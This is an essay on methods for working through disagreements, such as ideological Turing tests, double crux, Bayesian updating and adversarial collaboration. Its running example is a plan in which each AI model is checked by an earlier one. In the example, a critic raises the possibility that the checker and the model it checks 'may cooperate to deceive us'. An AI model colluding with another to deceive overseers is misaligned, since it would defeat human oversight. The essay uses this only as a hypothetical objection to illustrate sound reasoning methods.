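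Imitating the other side may also change the person doing it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, asked 203 university students to argue about divisive policies such as abortion law. They randomly assigned each student to argue for their own side or the opposite one. In an anonymous text chat, 151 students debated a partner, while the other 52 wrote their arguments without one. Other participants later judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. To win, a student had to argue better and seem sincere.

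Immediately after writing for the opposite side, people felt 0.45 standard deviations warmer towards those who disagreed with them. The researchers could no longer detect this effect at a follow-up two to six weeks later. People who debated for the opposite side were 0.26 standard deviations warmer straight away and 0.37 at the follow-up, but the gap between them and people who had debated for their own side was too small to rule out chance at either point. The researchers also ran all the debates before the writing sessions, without randomly assigning people to one or the other, so the study is weak evidence that debating works for longer than writing.

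Opinions on the policies moved further. People who wrote for the opposite side shifted towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.73 remained at the follow-up, while those who wrote for their own side barely changed. Whether writers fooled the judges made no reliable difference to how far they shifted. Gamba and colleagues conclude that preparing the argument changes people's minds, however well they perform. A proponent who prepares to argue the critic's case may therefore become more sympathetic to it without representing it accurately.

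### A group's reasons and one person's objection

In all these experiments, the imitator had to match a group, so the reasons most likely to pass are those that most of its members already give. Brand and colleagues explain that they asked writers what people on the other side would say, rather than asking for good reasons, because they wanted to find out whether writers knew which reasons were in circulation.

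Suppose the company behind the checking plan finds twenty people who oppose it. Writing as an opponent, the proponent says: "A model can't be trusted just because another model approved it. The checker may share its blind spots, or the two may cooperate to deceive us." The proponent passes the test if this statement, mixed in with statements by real opponents, gets as much agreement as theirs and nobody picks it out as a fake.

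Then the original critic reads it and says, "I suppose so, but that isn't what bothers me." The twenty opponents were right that the statement expresses what people like them usually think, but this critic's objection is different.

The critic might even fail, because an unusual reason can make a sincere person look like a fake. If they submit a statement about a meeting at which the fourth model's report comes back clean and everybody nods, some of the other opponents may never have thought of the problem that way and may give it a 3. In the comments on Caplan's post at Econlib, the economist David Friedman recalled defending Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, to a friendly stranger at Harvard. The stranger had clearly never heard his arguments, and finally asked whether he was defending Goldwater as a joke.

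A vague objection causes another difficulty because the critic has no finished version for the proponent to imitate. If the critic has said only "this just moves the hard part somewhere else", the proponent could write "I feel they've swept the real problem under the rug", and no judge could tell which sentence came from a real critic. The proponent would pass perfectly, but the objection would be as vague as before. A statement can pass an ITT without being checkable or decisive, and if the judges are people other than the critic, it can also misrepresent what this critic meant.

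The group version is still useful before the proponent and critic meet. A proponent who can't write anything that opponents of the plan would accept as a statement of their view probably hasn't understood the common objections, and should read more before trying to work out an uncommon one.

### "Complete and honest"

Some people have tried to make the test harder. *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* adds four conditions. The imitator must:

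- use no rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information;
- avoid making the other side look irrational;
- keep it up through very long debates, with experts asking the questions;
- do all this even in response to the arguments they would use for their real view.

The post argues that people can pass only if they accept that the other side is rational from some point of view and have no knockdown argument against it. If they had one, a judge could raise it, and they would have no good reply in character.

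A commenter replied that this makes Caplan's test a poor measure of understanding, which is all it was supposed to check. Suppose someone holds a mistaken view only because they haven't heard a certain fact, and would drop the view if they heard it. An imitator who knows the fact may understand the view perfectly and still fail, because the view has no good answer to that fact.

The commenter is right, but the harder test can still help a proponent and a critic. Suppose a colleague questions the proponent, who answers as the critic would. The proponent manages until the colleague says, "The company has problems with secret answers ready for every stage, so we'd know if the reports were wrong," and then can't think of a reply. The proponent can now ask the critic, who may not know about these problems and would withdraw the objection, or who may have an answer the proponent hasn't thought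 of, such as that no one will be able to write problems hard enough for the fifth model.

The critic probably couldn't pass this version either, even when speaking for themselves. Someone who can't yet say which step of a plan fails will not hold up in a long debate with experts, but that is no reason to think the objection is wrong.

### Rehearsing one person's view of AI risk

Nobody appears to have published a judged ITT on the danger from AI. *Ideological Turing Tests*, LessWrong's list of posts about ITTs, includes the results of a 2015 test on vegetarianism and a November 2025 attempt at one on effective altruism, but no comparable results for AI risk. An episode of the podcast Doom Debates about whether Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine called for violence has a section titled "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing Test", after the host, Liron Shapira. But that was a conversation,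 and the other person almost certainly knew which side Shapira was on.

Shapira learned more from a 2024 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks it could take a century to build AI with general human abilities. Shapira expects it much sooner and considers it extremely dangerous. He prepared by reading nearly everything Hanson had written about the danger and rehearsing Hanson's side as an ITT. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he admits that this "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". He says most of his guests have only a few connected beliefs, so he can soon reconstruct their position. Hanson's position rests on many interconnected claims and studies, and Shapira spent much of the debate asking about them.

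This is one debater's impression, and he doesn't list what he got wrong. But Hanson has been publishing his views on the subject since at least 2008, and if his position is hard to rehearse, the position of a critic who has said only one vague sentence will be harder.

Shapira did, however, compare his rehearsal with the answers of the person he was imitating, and a proponent can do the same. This comparison works even with a critic who can't explain much, because the critic only has to say yes or no. The proponent describes ten versions of the checking plan. The critic privately marks the ones they would oppose, and the proponent privately predicts the marks. This test needs a pass mark too. If the critic opposes six of the ten, guessing "opposes" every time would get six right, so the proponent has to do clearly better than that.

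Suppose the proponent gets nine right and misses one, a version in which people verify all the checker's reports but take a year to do it. The proponent expected the critic to accept this version because people would find out which reports were correct. The critic opposes it because the company will have used the newly trusted model to approve the next one before the results arrive. The critic had never mentioned timing, and the proponent's restatement had left it out. The revised objection is that people must be able to assess each report before the company relies on it.

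## Cruxes, double crux and crux maps

The critic of the checking plan can now say what worries them: people must be able to assess each of the checker's reports before the company relies on it. The proponent understands this and still thinks the plan will work. To get further, the two need to find what their disagreement depends on by looking for cruxes. A person's crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change their conclusion. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. "Double crux" is also the name of the technique for finding one.

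The technique comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Duncan Sabien, who worked there, described it in an essay that was circulating by the end of 2016, and again in CFAR's handbook. The proponent has to say what would make them abandon the plan, which restating, steelmanning and imitating don't require.

### What makes a claim a double crux

Call the claim that the plan works A. The proponent believes A and the critic doesn't. Sabien tells them to look for another claim, B, that meets these conditions:

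- The proponent thinks B is true and the critic thinks it is false.
- If B turned out to be false, the proponent would give up A.
- If B turned out to be true, the critic would accept A.

A is true if B is true, and false if B is false. Ideally, B is also more concrete than A and easier to investigate.

Finding B counts as a success even if nobody knows yet whether B is true. For example, two people who disagree about school uniforms might come to agree that schools should have them if they prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. They still disagree about uniforms, but they now agree on which question to investigate.

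For the checking plan, B could be "a checker that is accurate where people can verify answers stays accurate where they cannot". The proponent tacitly assumes B, because the plan uses a checker's record on work people can follow to justify trusting it on work they can't. The critic's objection depends on B being false, because if B were true, nobody would need to assess every report.

### The five steps

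Sabien's handbook chapter sets out the search in five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60 percent against 90.
2. Operationalize it, which means replacing a loose claim with one that a stated procedure can settle. Define the terms, pick a specific case and, where possible, argue about what to do.
3. Seek double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes, then the two compare lists and keep looking together.
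4. Resonate. Imagine that B is true, then that it is false, and notice any reluctance to change your conclusion.
5. Repeat, with B as the new disagreement, until you reach something you can look up or test.

The proponent gives the checking plan a 70 percent chance of working and the critic gives it 20. They agree to count it as working if none of the first five models does serious harm through a fault that its checker missed. The proponent then lists three claims: a checker's accuracy will carry over to harder work, the models don't share errors, and the company won't skip checks to save time. The critic lists two: people won't be able to assess the later reports, and the company will rely on those reports anyway.

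No item appears on both lists. But when the proponent reads out the item about accuracy, the critic says, "If I believed that, I wouldn't need anyone to assess the reports." They write B on the whiteboard.

The fourth step guards against a crux that only sounds right. In an example from Sabien's essay, someone says that uniforms would halve bullying, notices their own doubts, and replaces the claim with a vaguer one about overt bullying. The critic of the checking plan might imagine learning that B is true and still feel a little uneasy, because the company could stop checking when a competitor gets ahead. The critic would then add that worry to the list.

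A critic who can't answer "why?" can instead describe what they expect to happen if the other side gets its way. Narrowing the question also helps, because people find it easier to say how much of the next $10,000 should go to research than whether research matters more than advertising. A quick test for vagueness, suggested in the comments on the essay, is to reverse a claim and see whether it still sounds reasonable. "Oversight gets harder as models improve" and "oversight gets easier as models improve" could both sound reasonable, so neither is precise enough to be a crux. "This checker found 95 of the 100 faults we planted" passes the test because it becomes plainly false when reversed.

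### When only one person knows the technique

Sabien calls double crux the weak version when only one of the two people has heard of the technique. Announcing it can then backfire, because an angry person asked to discuss their underlying reasons may suspect a trap. Sabien advises approaching the other person with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and going first, by laying out your own reasons and saying what would prove them wrong.

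The proponent might say, "I'm counting on the checker to be as accurate on work we can't follow as on work we can. If that's wrong, I'd drop the plan. What do you see that I don't?" The critic can answer without hearing the word "crux". One reader of the essay had instead suggested reasons for other people's beliefs and asked whether they agreed, and reported that it went badly. The reader suspected that people could tell that a counterargument would follow each suggestion.

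If the proponent names a crux first, the critic may adopt it for lack of another. For the same reason, Sabien advises people to look for their own cruxes before hearing anyone else's. A proponent who expects the critic to have something to say should let the critic speak first.

If one person has clear cruxes and the other is struggling to find any, Sabien thinks it is fine to focus on the clear ones. This suits a vague objection well, because the proponent has usually thought about the plan for months and can list what it depends on. A critic who can't build their own argument may still be able to point to the item on that list that looks doubtful.

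### Is B just A again?

One of the essay's readers asked how B can explain A if the two claims are logically equivalent. "If not B then not A" means the same as "if A then B", so combining it with "if B then A" makes A and B true in exactly the same circumstances. For example, "aluminium is worse than steel" is equivalent to "steel is better than aluminium" and so fits the formula, but it adds nothing to the discussion.

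Another reader replied that two claims can be true together and still differ in what they reveal. Suppose Alice prefers aluminium because it doesn't rust, and Bob prefers steel because it is stronger. By giving their reasons, they can see that they mean different things by "better". The objector answered that they could have found this out by defining the word. That answer is fair, and it shows that the formula leaves out what makes a crux useful, which is that B has to be easier to investigate than A.

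Dan, a member of CFAR's staff, replied more helpfully that a belief usually depends on many conditions. He might favour uniforms because they reduce bullying, but also because they aren't too expensive and don't interfere with learning. Whether they reduce bullying settles the question only if he takes the other conditions for granted. "If B then A" is therefore shorthand for "if B, then probably A", and probabilities can express that directly.

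Suppose the proponent and the critic each estimate how likely B is, and how likely the plan is to work in either case:

| | Proponent | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| B is true | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The plan works, if B is true | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The plan works, if B is false | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The plan works, overall | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The last row follows from the others. With P(A|B) standing for the probability of A if B is true, the rule is:

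P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

This gives 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.70 for the proponent and 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.20 for the critic.

B is clearly a different claim from A. The proponent thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the plan fails even if B is true, perhaps because the company skips checks, and a 10 percent chance that it works even if B is false, perhaps because the later models happen to be harmless. The reader's objection applies only if both figures are zero.

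To find out whether B is a crux, the proponent can use the critic's probability for B and keep their own figures for everything else. The proponent's confidence in the plan then falls to 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.25. This narrows the gap between the two from 50 points to five, so B accounts for most of the disagreement. Similarly, if the critic used the proponent's 0.80 for B, the critic's confidence would rise to 0.65. If both learned whether B is true, they would end up close together either way, at 0.85 and 0.80 if it is true and at 0.10 and 0.05 if it is false.

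By comparison, C, "the checker does not share the other model's errors", which the proponent put on their list, is a poor crux. The proponent thinks C is 90 percent likely, and gives the plan a 0.72 chance if C is true and 0.52 if it is false, which again comes to 0.70 overall. The critic thinks C is only 30 percent likely, but if the proponent adopted that figure, their confidence in the plan would fall only to 0.58.

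The two people disagree by 0.6 on both B and C, but B matters more to the proponent. Whether B is true changes the plan's chances by 0.75, while whether C is true changes them by 0.20. Multiplying each figure by 0.6 shows how far the proponent's confidence in the plan would fall if they adopted the other person's view, which is 0.45 for B and 0.12 for C. A long, heated and well-informed argument about C could therefore leave both people's views of the plan roughly unchanged.

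Such figures are rough, but the ranking can stay the same even if they contain large errors. If the proponent's 0.10 should have been 0.30, adopting the critic's view of B would still move the proponent by 33 points, nearly three times as much as adopting their view of C.

### When a view rests on many reasons

Some views have no single crux. In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argued that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. His own opinions about whether God exists, or how high the top rate of British income tax should be, rested on many considerations, and he could give up the most important one without changing his mind. Even when both people have a crux, they may have different ones.

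Suppose the critic of the checking plan has eight unrelated worries. They think each is 70 percent likely to be justified and would reject the plan if five or more were. That makes them 81 percent sure that they should reject it. If the proponent completely refutes one worry, the figure falls to 65 percent, so the critic still objects. Refuting a second lowers it to 42 percent, and a third to 17 percent. A proponent who gave up after the first refutation might call the critic stubborn, even though the critic had responded as they should.

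Sabien discusses a similar case, a person with "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and advises saying so and continuing in whatever way seems best. Lewis suggested a more definite procedure, based on watching very good philosophers argue. Each person offers the considerations that weigh most with them. The two then rank these by how much discussing each one is likely to change someone's mind, start at the top, and move to the next when progress slows. They don't expect to agree by the end, and they leave alone any belief too firmly held to change in an afternoon. This procedure is better for the critic with eight worries, and it still works when a double crux exists, because the double crux would be at the top of the list.

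Lewis also proposed a check on claimed cruxes. In the strict sense, nobody can consistently be surer of a belief than of its crux. Someone might be 90 percent sure that a tax rise would be bad, and name as their crux that it would cause a recession, which they think 60 percent likely. But naming that crux means they would stop thinking the rise was bad if it caused no recession, so they should be at most 60 percent sure that it is bad. Lewis offered a bet, at odds of five to one in the other side's favour, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would fail this check.

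Eli Tyre, who taught double crux at CFAR and ran day-long sessions to improve it, replied that a long list of reasons can conceal a crux. Most people have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments, but those reasons would all become irrelevant if they learned they were standing on the Moon. Tyre had seen real disagreements work this way. In one argument, a person was astonished to discover that the other thought open borders would hardly increase immigration. They settled that question with published statistics and a rough calculation.

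Surprise of this kind is a good sign that a crux is near, and so is an easy concession. Tyre described a person who accepts every argument about the harm of global warming but still doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they think things are so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) would help. If the critic of the checking plan readily grants that the checker is honest, accurate and unlike the model it checks, the proponent should stop arguing for those claims and ask what the critic is taking for granted.

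People disagree about how often a double crux exists. In the comments on Sabien's handbook chapter, someone replying from CFAR's side estimated that perhaps a third of beliefs have a single dominant crux. Another commenter calculated that both people would then have one about 10 percent of the time, and that their cruxes would match in about 5 percent of cases. The first commenter agreed that 5 percent "sounds about right". A few years earlier, a CFAR instructor had written that he would lean towards giving up work on the technique if people could find double cruxes in only 10 to 25 percent of disagreements.

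Participants at CFAR's workshops reported far more success. After about 20 minutes of practice, 49 percent of 124 people said they had found a double crux. They had chosen their own topics, which probably helped. They had also just learned the technique and may have wanted it to work. A commenter on the handbook chapter imagined a student and an admired teacher, both eager for a crux, who make one up and count it as a success. Someone replying from CFAR's side called this plausible but said the estimate of a third allowed for it, partly because it drew on whether people changed their minds later, when the facts came in. That is the right check, but it isn't possible within a 20-minute exercise.

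People can be wrong to let an opinion depend on a crux, even a genuine one. Lewis thought that people who find a crux should worry, because careful thinkers seldom let a controversial opinion depend on a single doubtful claim. Two people who agree that everything depends on B may have overlooked the same alternatives. They can guard against this by showing B to someone else who knows the subject and asking what the two of them have missed.

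### Crux maps

People soon lose track of several claims in conversation, so Sabien recommends using paper or a whiteboard. A crux map is a diagram of the claims a disagreement rests on and how they affect the conclusion. The pair write the disputed claim, A, at the top, the claims it depends on below it, and the claims those depend on below them. Beside each claim, they write the probability each person gives it. On each connecting line, they write how likely the upper claim would be if the lower one were true, and how likely if it were false. They can then see which claims matter to A and have widely different probabilities from the two people.

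It also shows what the pair lose by moving to a claim that is easier to check. Nobody can directly verify B, because it is about work that people can't assess. So the pair add claim D below it, which says that a checker that is accurate where junior staff can verify answers stays accurate where only senior staff can. The company could test D this month. Suppose the proponent thinks D is 80 percent likely, and gives B a 90 percent chance if D is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. Their overall probability for B is still 80 percent.

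If D turned out to be false, and affected the plan only through B, the proponent's confidence in the plan would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. If B itself turned out to be false, it would fall to 0.10. Claims further down the map have less influence because the effects multiply along the way. Whether B is true changes confidence in A by 0.75, and whether D is true changes confidence in B by 0.50, so whether D is true changes confidence in A by 0.375. Three or four levels down, the pair can end up with a claim that they can check but that hardly affects A.

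The shape of the map can also mislead people. Kialo is a website that arranges arguments for and against a claim as a branching tree. One reader of the double crux essay found it a good basic tool for mapping these conversations, but complained that users couldn't link one discussion to another, so the same argument appeared in many places. In a disagreement about a plan, this repetition can lead to double counting. For example, "the checker is honest" supports both B and the claim that the company will hear about faults in time. Someone who sees it on two branches may count it as two reasons, even though a single discovery could remove the support from both.

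### What users report

The handbook chapter describes double crux as a preliminary technique that has "yet to receive formal study". CFAR's informal evidence suggests that people enjoy using it, but it is less clear how much the search for a crux adds.

At the workshops, participants who had found a double crux rated the value of their conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, only slightly more than the 7.56 from those who hadn't. The ease of finding something to disagree about seemed to matter more, since participants who had found that easy gave an average of 8.14 and the rest gave 7.08.

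This fits an objection several people have made. A reader of Sabien's essay suspected that the technique works mainly because it gives people something to do other than try to win. Lewis argued that its real strengths are the habits it requires, such as being willing to change your mind, and that people who already have those habits gain nothing from searching for cruxes. A defender replied that a crux keeps the conversation on something specific and stops people from deciding afterwards that the point they lost was never important. Another defender agreed, but thought that much of the value does come from the change of attitude.

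In an informal comparison by CFAR, Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half of a workshop, while another instructor discussed with the other half how arguments go wrong and what a good one looks like. The double crux group then did noticeably better at resolving disagreements. But the instructor who reported this gave no figures, and pointed out that nobody had told the other half to turn their disagreements into concrete predictions. The second of the five steps might therefore explain the whole difference, and the search for a shared crux might have added nothing.

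People who taught themselves from the essay had mixed results. At a meetup in Chicago, pairs spent about 15 minutes at blackboards on topics such as whether reading the news has any practical value. Several disagreements vanished once the pairs defined their terms. One person came to accept every factual claim they thought their view of cryonics depended on, but still felt doubtful. Another changed his mind about state schools and then couldn't reconstruct an argument that convinced him. Another group tried to practise on views that none of its members held, and kept running out of things to say. They also spent up to an hour agreeing on what "objective moral truth" meant.

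*Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)* reported in 2017 that the technique hadn't spread beyond circles close to CFAR, and that people seemed to learn it mostly by word of mouth. CFAR moved away from the strict form and, according to the reply in the handbook's comments, came to favour "the spirit of double crux", which includes working on your own cruxes, looking for concrete claims and not hiding your reasons. Tyre likewise used one-sided versions far more often than the symmetrical one.

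### Looking in the wrong place

Pairs who search for cruxes can forget to look anything up. A commenter on the handbook chapter compared one discussion among people who practised double crux to people with no medical knowledge arguing over whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. In the commenter's view, they should have opened a textbook instead of searching one another's beliefs for something testable. The handbook does mention research and experiments, but most of its instructions tell people to examine their own thinking.

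Dan partly answers this in his account of the best uses for double crux. He had in mind cases where the other person is one of the best sources available and no reference work can settle the question, such as two founders deciding whether to concentrate on their product, or two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party. The checking plan is partly like these cases, because only the critic can say what bothers the critic. But other researchers may already have measured how a checker's accuracy changes as the work gets harder, so once the pair have written down B, they should spend an hour reading before they argue about it.

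Double crux can also stall because people disagree about what counts as evidence. One reader of the essay asked what happens when a person who relies on observation argues with one who relies on faith. Their cruxes all lead back to how to decide what to believe, and they have no shared way of settling that. Other readers mostly agreed that no method can be sure of resolving such a dispute. A more useful reply was that people usually believed things before they had a theory of evidence, so asking how they first came to their view can help.

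People in the same profession can have a milder form of this problem. The proponent may trust measured results, while the critic, after twenty years of auditing software, judges a scheme by its resemblance to past failures. They can agree on B and on every probability that follows from it, and still disagree over whether any trial the company could run would provide evidence about B. It is better to find that out before the company pays for the trial. If the critic says that no trial would change their mind, the proponent can ask which past failures led them to that view, and whether any similar scheme turned out well.

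### Software for finding cruxes

Sabien suggests a three-person version of double crux, in which the least active person listens, works out how the other two are misunderstanding each other, and translates between them. Most pairs don't have a third person available, so programmers have tried using a language model instead.

*Announcing the Double Crux Bot*, from January 2024, introduced a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT to guide two people through double crux on Slack and Discord. Its makers released a test version and asked for feedback to judge whether it was useful. They stopped running it in May 2025 and no longer maintain it, though anyone can still use the code.

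General-purpose chatbots have since made a special program less necessary. In November 2025, ChatGPT gained group chats, in which several people can talk with the model together. The pair have to tell the model what to do, and each person should send it their cruxes privately before it suggests any. The model can then look for cruxes that mean the same thing in different words, as the proponent's "accuracy will carry over" and the critic's "nobody can assess the reports" nearly did. It can also ask for the probabilities and work out how much each claim would change each person's view.

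If the model proposes a shared crux before the critic has written anything, it may well suggest shared errors again, and the critic might agree that they sound important. Asking the critic for the numbers gives them a chance to notice that shared errors would hardly change their verdict.

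## Asking what observation would change someone's mind

The proponent and the critic of the checking plan disagree mainly about B, the claim that if a checker is accurate on answers people can verify, it will also be accurate on answers they can't. They have written B on a whiteboard but still don't know whether it is true, so each can now ask the other, "What would you have to see to change your mind?"

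### Where the question comes from

The question owes much of its standing to the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* came out in German in 1934. Popper wanted to separate science from other kinds of thinking, and he thought supporting examples were too easy to find. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He therefore called a theory scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, which makes it falsifiable.

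Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard, because Einstein had predicted how far the sun would bend starlight and astronomers could have found otherwise during the eclipse of 1919. Popper thought Alfred Adler's psychology did not meet it, because no behavior could count against the theory. An Adlerian could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

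Popper thought untestable ideas could be meaningful and valuable, as the idea of atoms was long before anyone could test it, but people who quote him at a critic often forget this. He also pointed out that observation can prove that something exists, such as a black swan, but failing to find it never proves that it doesn't. The objection "This just moves the hard part somewhere else" is partly a claim of this sort, since the critic is asserting that a difficulty exists somewhere in the plan. One bad result could, however, refute the proponent's claim that every checker in the chain will be accurate enough.

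### Observations, probabilities, bets and experiments

The simplest form of the question asks what observation would change the critic's mind. The critic might say, "I'd want to see a checker correctly mark work that nobody in the room could have marked." This is a good start, but the critic hasn't said how often the checker must be right, or how far a success would change their mind.

Asking for probabilities fills the gap. The company could test the checker on problems of increasing difficulty whose answers it already has but hides from the checker and the staff who run it. The test succeeds (outcome E) if the checker is nearly as accurate on the hardest problems as on the easiest. The proponent and the critic agree that E has a 90 percent chance if B is true, since even a good checker may get a few odd problems wrong. They give E a 30 percent chance if B is false, because a checker that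 will fail later might still handle the hardest problems the company can test it on today.

Each can then calculate the probability of a success. The proponent gives B a probability of 0.80, so the result is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.78. The critic gives B a probability of 0.20 and gets 0.42 from the same calculation.

Those numbers are far enough apart for a bet. If the proponent puts up £60, the critic puts up £40 and the winner takes the £100, each expects to gain £18 by their own estimate. People tend to think harder about an estimate when they will lose money if it is wrong. But a bet is poorly suited to the worry that a plan will end in catastrophe, because the critic might then be unable to collect.

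A bet also needs a question that both people will agree has been settled. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years scientists would find the brain activity that corresponds to consciousness. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that Koch conceded on stage in New York in June 2023. He had little choice, because the deadline had arrived and the field still had more than 20 serious theories.

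The most demanding form of the question asks both people to design an experiment together and say beforehand what each result would mean.

### What the trial would change

Suppose the company runs the trial and the checker succeeds. Bayes' rule gives each person's new probability for B:

P(B|E) = P(B) × P(E|B) / P(E)

For the proponent, this is 0.80 × 0.9 / 0.78, or about 0.92. Putting that figure into the earlier calculation of the plan's chances gives 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.10, or about 0.79. The other figures follow in the same way, provided that the trial is evidence about the plan only because it is evidence about B.

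| | Proponent | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| B is true, before the trial | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B is true, after a success | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| B is true, after a failure | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| The plan works, before the trial | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The plan works, after a success | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| The plan works, after a failure | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Both people move in the same direction whatever happens, and they still disagree afterwards. The 50-point gap between them shrinks to about 42 points after a success and about 30 after a failure. A critic who goes from 0.20 to 0.37 has changed their estimate as much as they promised to, but still expects the plan to fail. A proponent who took "I'd change my mind" to mean "I'd support the plan" would feel cheated.

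A failure shifts the pair's odds more than a success does, because a failure is seven times as likely if B is false as if B is true, while a success is only three times as likely if B is true as if B is false. Three successes in a row would bring the critic to 0.70 and the proponent to 0.84, but only if each trial could fail for different reasons, because running the same kind of problem three times mostly repeats the first result.

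### Blaming something else

Now suppose the checker fails, and the proponent says, "The hardest problems were badly worded."

They may well have been. The proponent expected success because they assumed B and several other things, including that the answers were correct, the wording was clear and the staff had set up the checker properly. A failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. It is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a single counterexample will end an argument, because a determined defender can always blame one of the other assumptions instead of B.

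When an observation contradicts a theory, blaming another assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they blamed an unseen planet, worked out where it must be and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they blamed another unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit. Both explanations were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet in a particular part of the sky.

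The pair can calculate how much the proponent's excuse affects the conclusion. Before the trial, the proponent said that an accurate checker had a 90 percent chance of success. Blaming the wording now implies that the chance was lower, perhaps 50 percent. With that figure, the failure reduces the proponent's confidence in the plan only to 0.66, not to 0.37. The rules of probability allow the lower estimate, but the proponent made it after seeing the result.

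The usual remedy is to agree in advance what each result will mean and write it down. It also helps if each person lists the excuses they might be tempted to make, so the company can deal with them before the trial. Independent experts can check the wording and the answers, and a few easy problems can show whether the staff have set up the checker properly. If somebody thinks of a new excuse afterwards, the others can ask what it predicts, as the astronomers' excuses predicted a planet.

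### Opponents who design the test together

Researchers who do this with a rival call it adversarial collaboration. Kahneman named the method, which he thought of while settling a dispute with his wife and fellow psychologist, Anne Treisman. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) is the best-known early example. They presented the method as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already done something similar with two scientific opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

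The dispute was about Linda, an invented woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people make this mistake because they judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the word "and" causes the mistake, at least when researchers ask how many women like Linda fit each description. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone who is either, as "friends and colleagues" does in a party invitation.

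Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the mistake would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. Each student judged only one of the descriptions in the table. After the first experiment, each side could ask for one more experiment. Hertwig asked for one without the unrelated "filler" items that students had also been judging, and Kahneman asked for one with more of them.

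| Of 100 people like Linda, how many are... | One filler item | No filler (Hertwig's request) | Five fillers (Kahneman's request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right about the first and last experiments, and Hertwig about the one he had asked for. Neither had expected the filler items to matter so much.

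The article records what each man predicted, but no promise about what he would give up if he was wrong. The two men still disagreed at the end, though both made concessions. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the mistake. Kahneman conceded that in some conditions people don't rely on resemblance, and called the result without fillers a complete surprise. He suggested that people think more analytically about a single item, and proposed testing this after-the-fact explanation by distracting them, which should bring the mistake back.

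Their published advice is stricter than what they report doing. They advise opponents to identify results that would change their minds "at least to some extent", and to have the arbiter record how each opponent would interpret unwelcome results. They also advise opponents to assume that the first study will be inconclusive, because people become so inventive when they dislike a result.

Other researchers later repeated the study with 1,032 people, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, they found the mistake again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation. But they found no mistake for James, a second invented character from the original study, which counts against the view that the mistake happens everywhere.

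### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration began in 2018 between supporters of two theories of consciousness. In global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading proponent is Stanislas Dehaene, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it to other areas. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself, and the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain. Experiments that each side ran alone had persuaded few opponents. In a later survey of more than 400 published experiments on consciousness, described in Quanta Magazine, researchers could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support.

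Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, set out which results would support, challenge or refute each theory, and both sides endorsed the predictions. Neutral laboratories then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half while recording their brain activity. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published the results in *Nature*. Both theories passed some tests, and each failed one that mattered:

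| Theory | What both sides agreed would challenge it | What the laboratories found | What a supporter said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | No burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appears and again when it vanishes | A burst when it appeared, but generally none when it vanished | Dehaene suspected that viewers' minds had wandered |
| Integrated information | No lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while the picture is visible | Only brief synchrony | Melanie Boly said the recordings might have sampled too few places |

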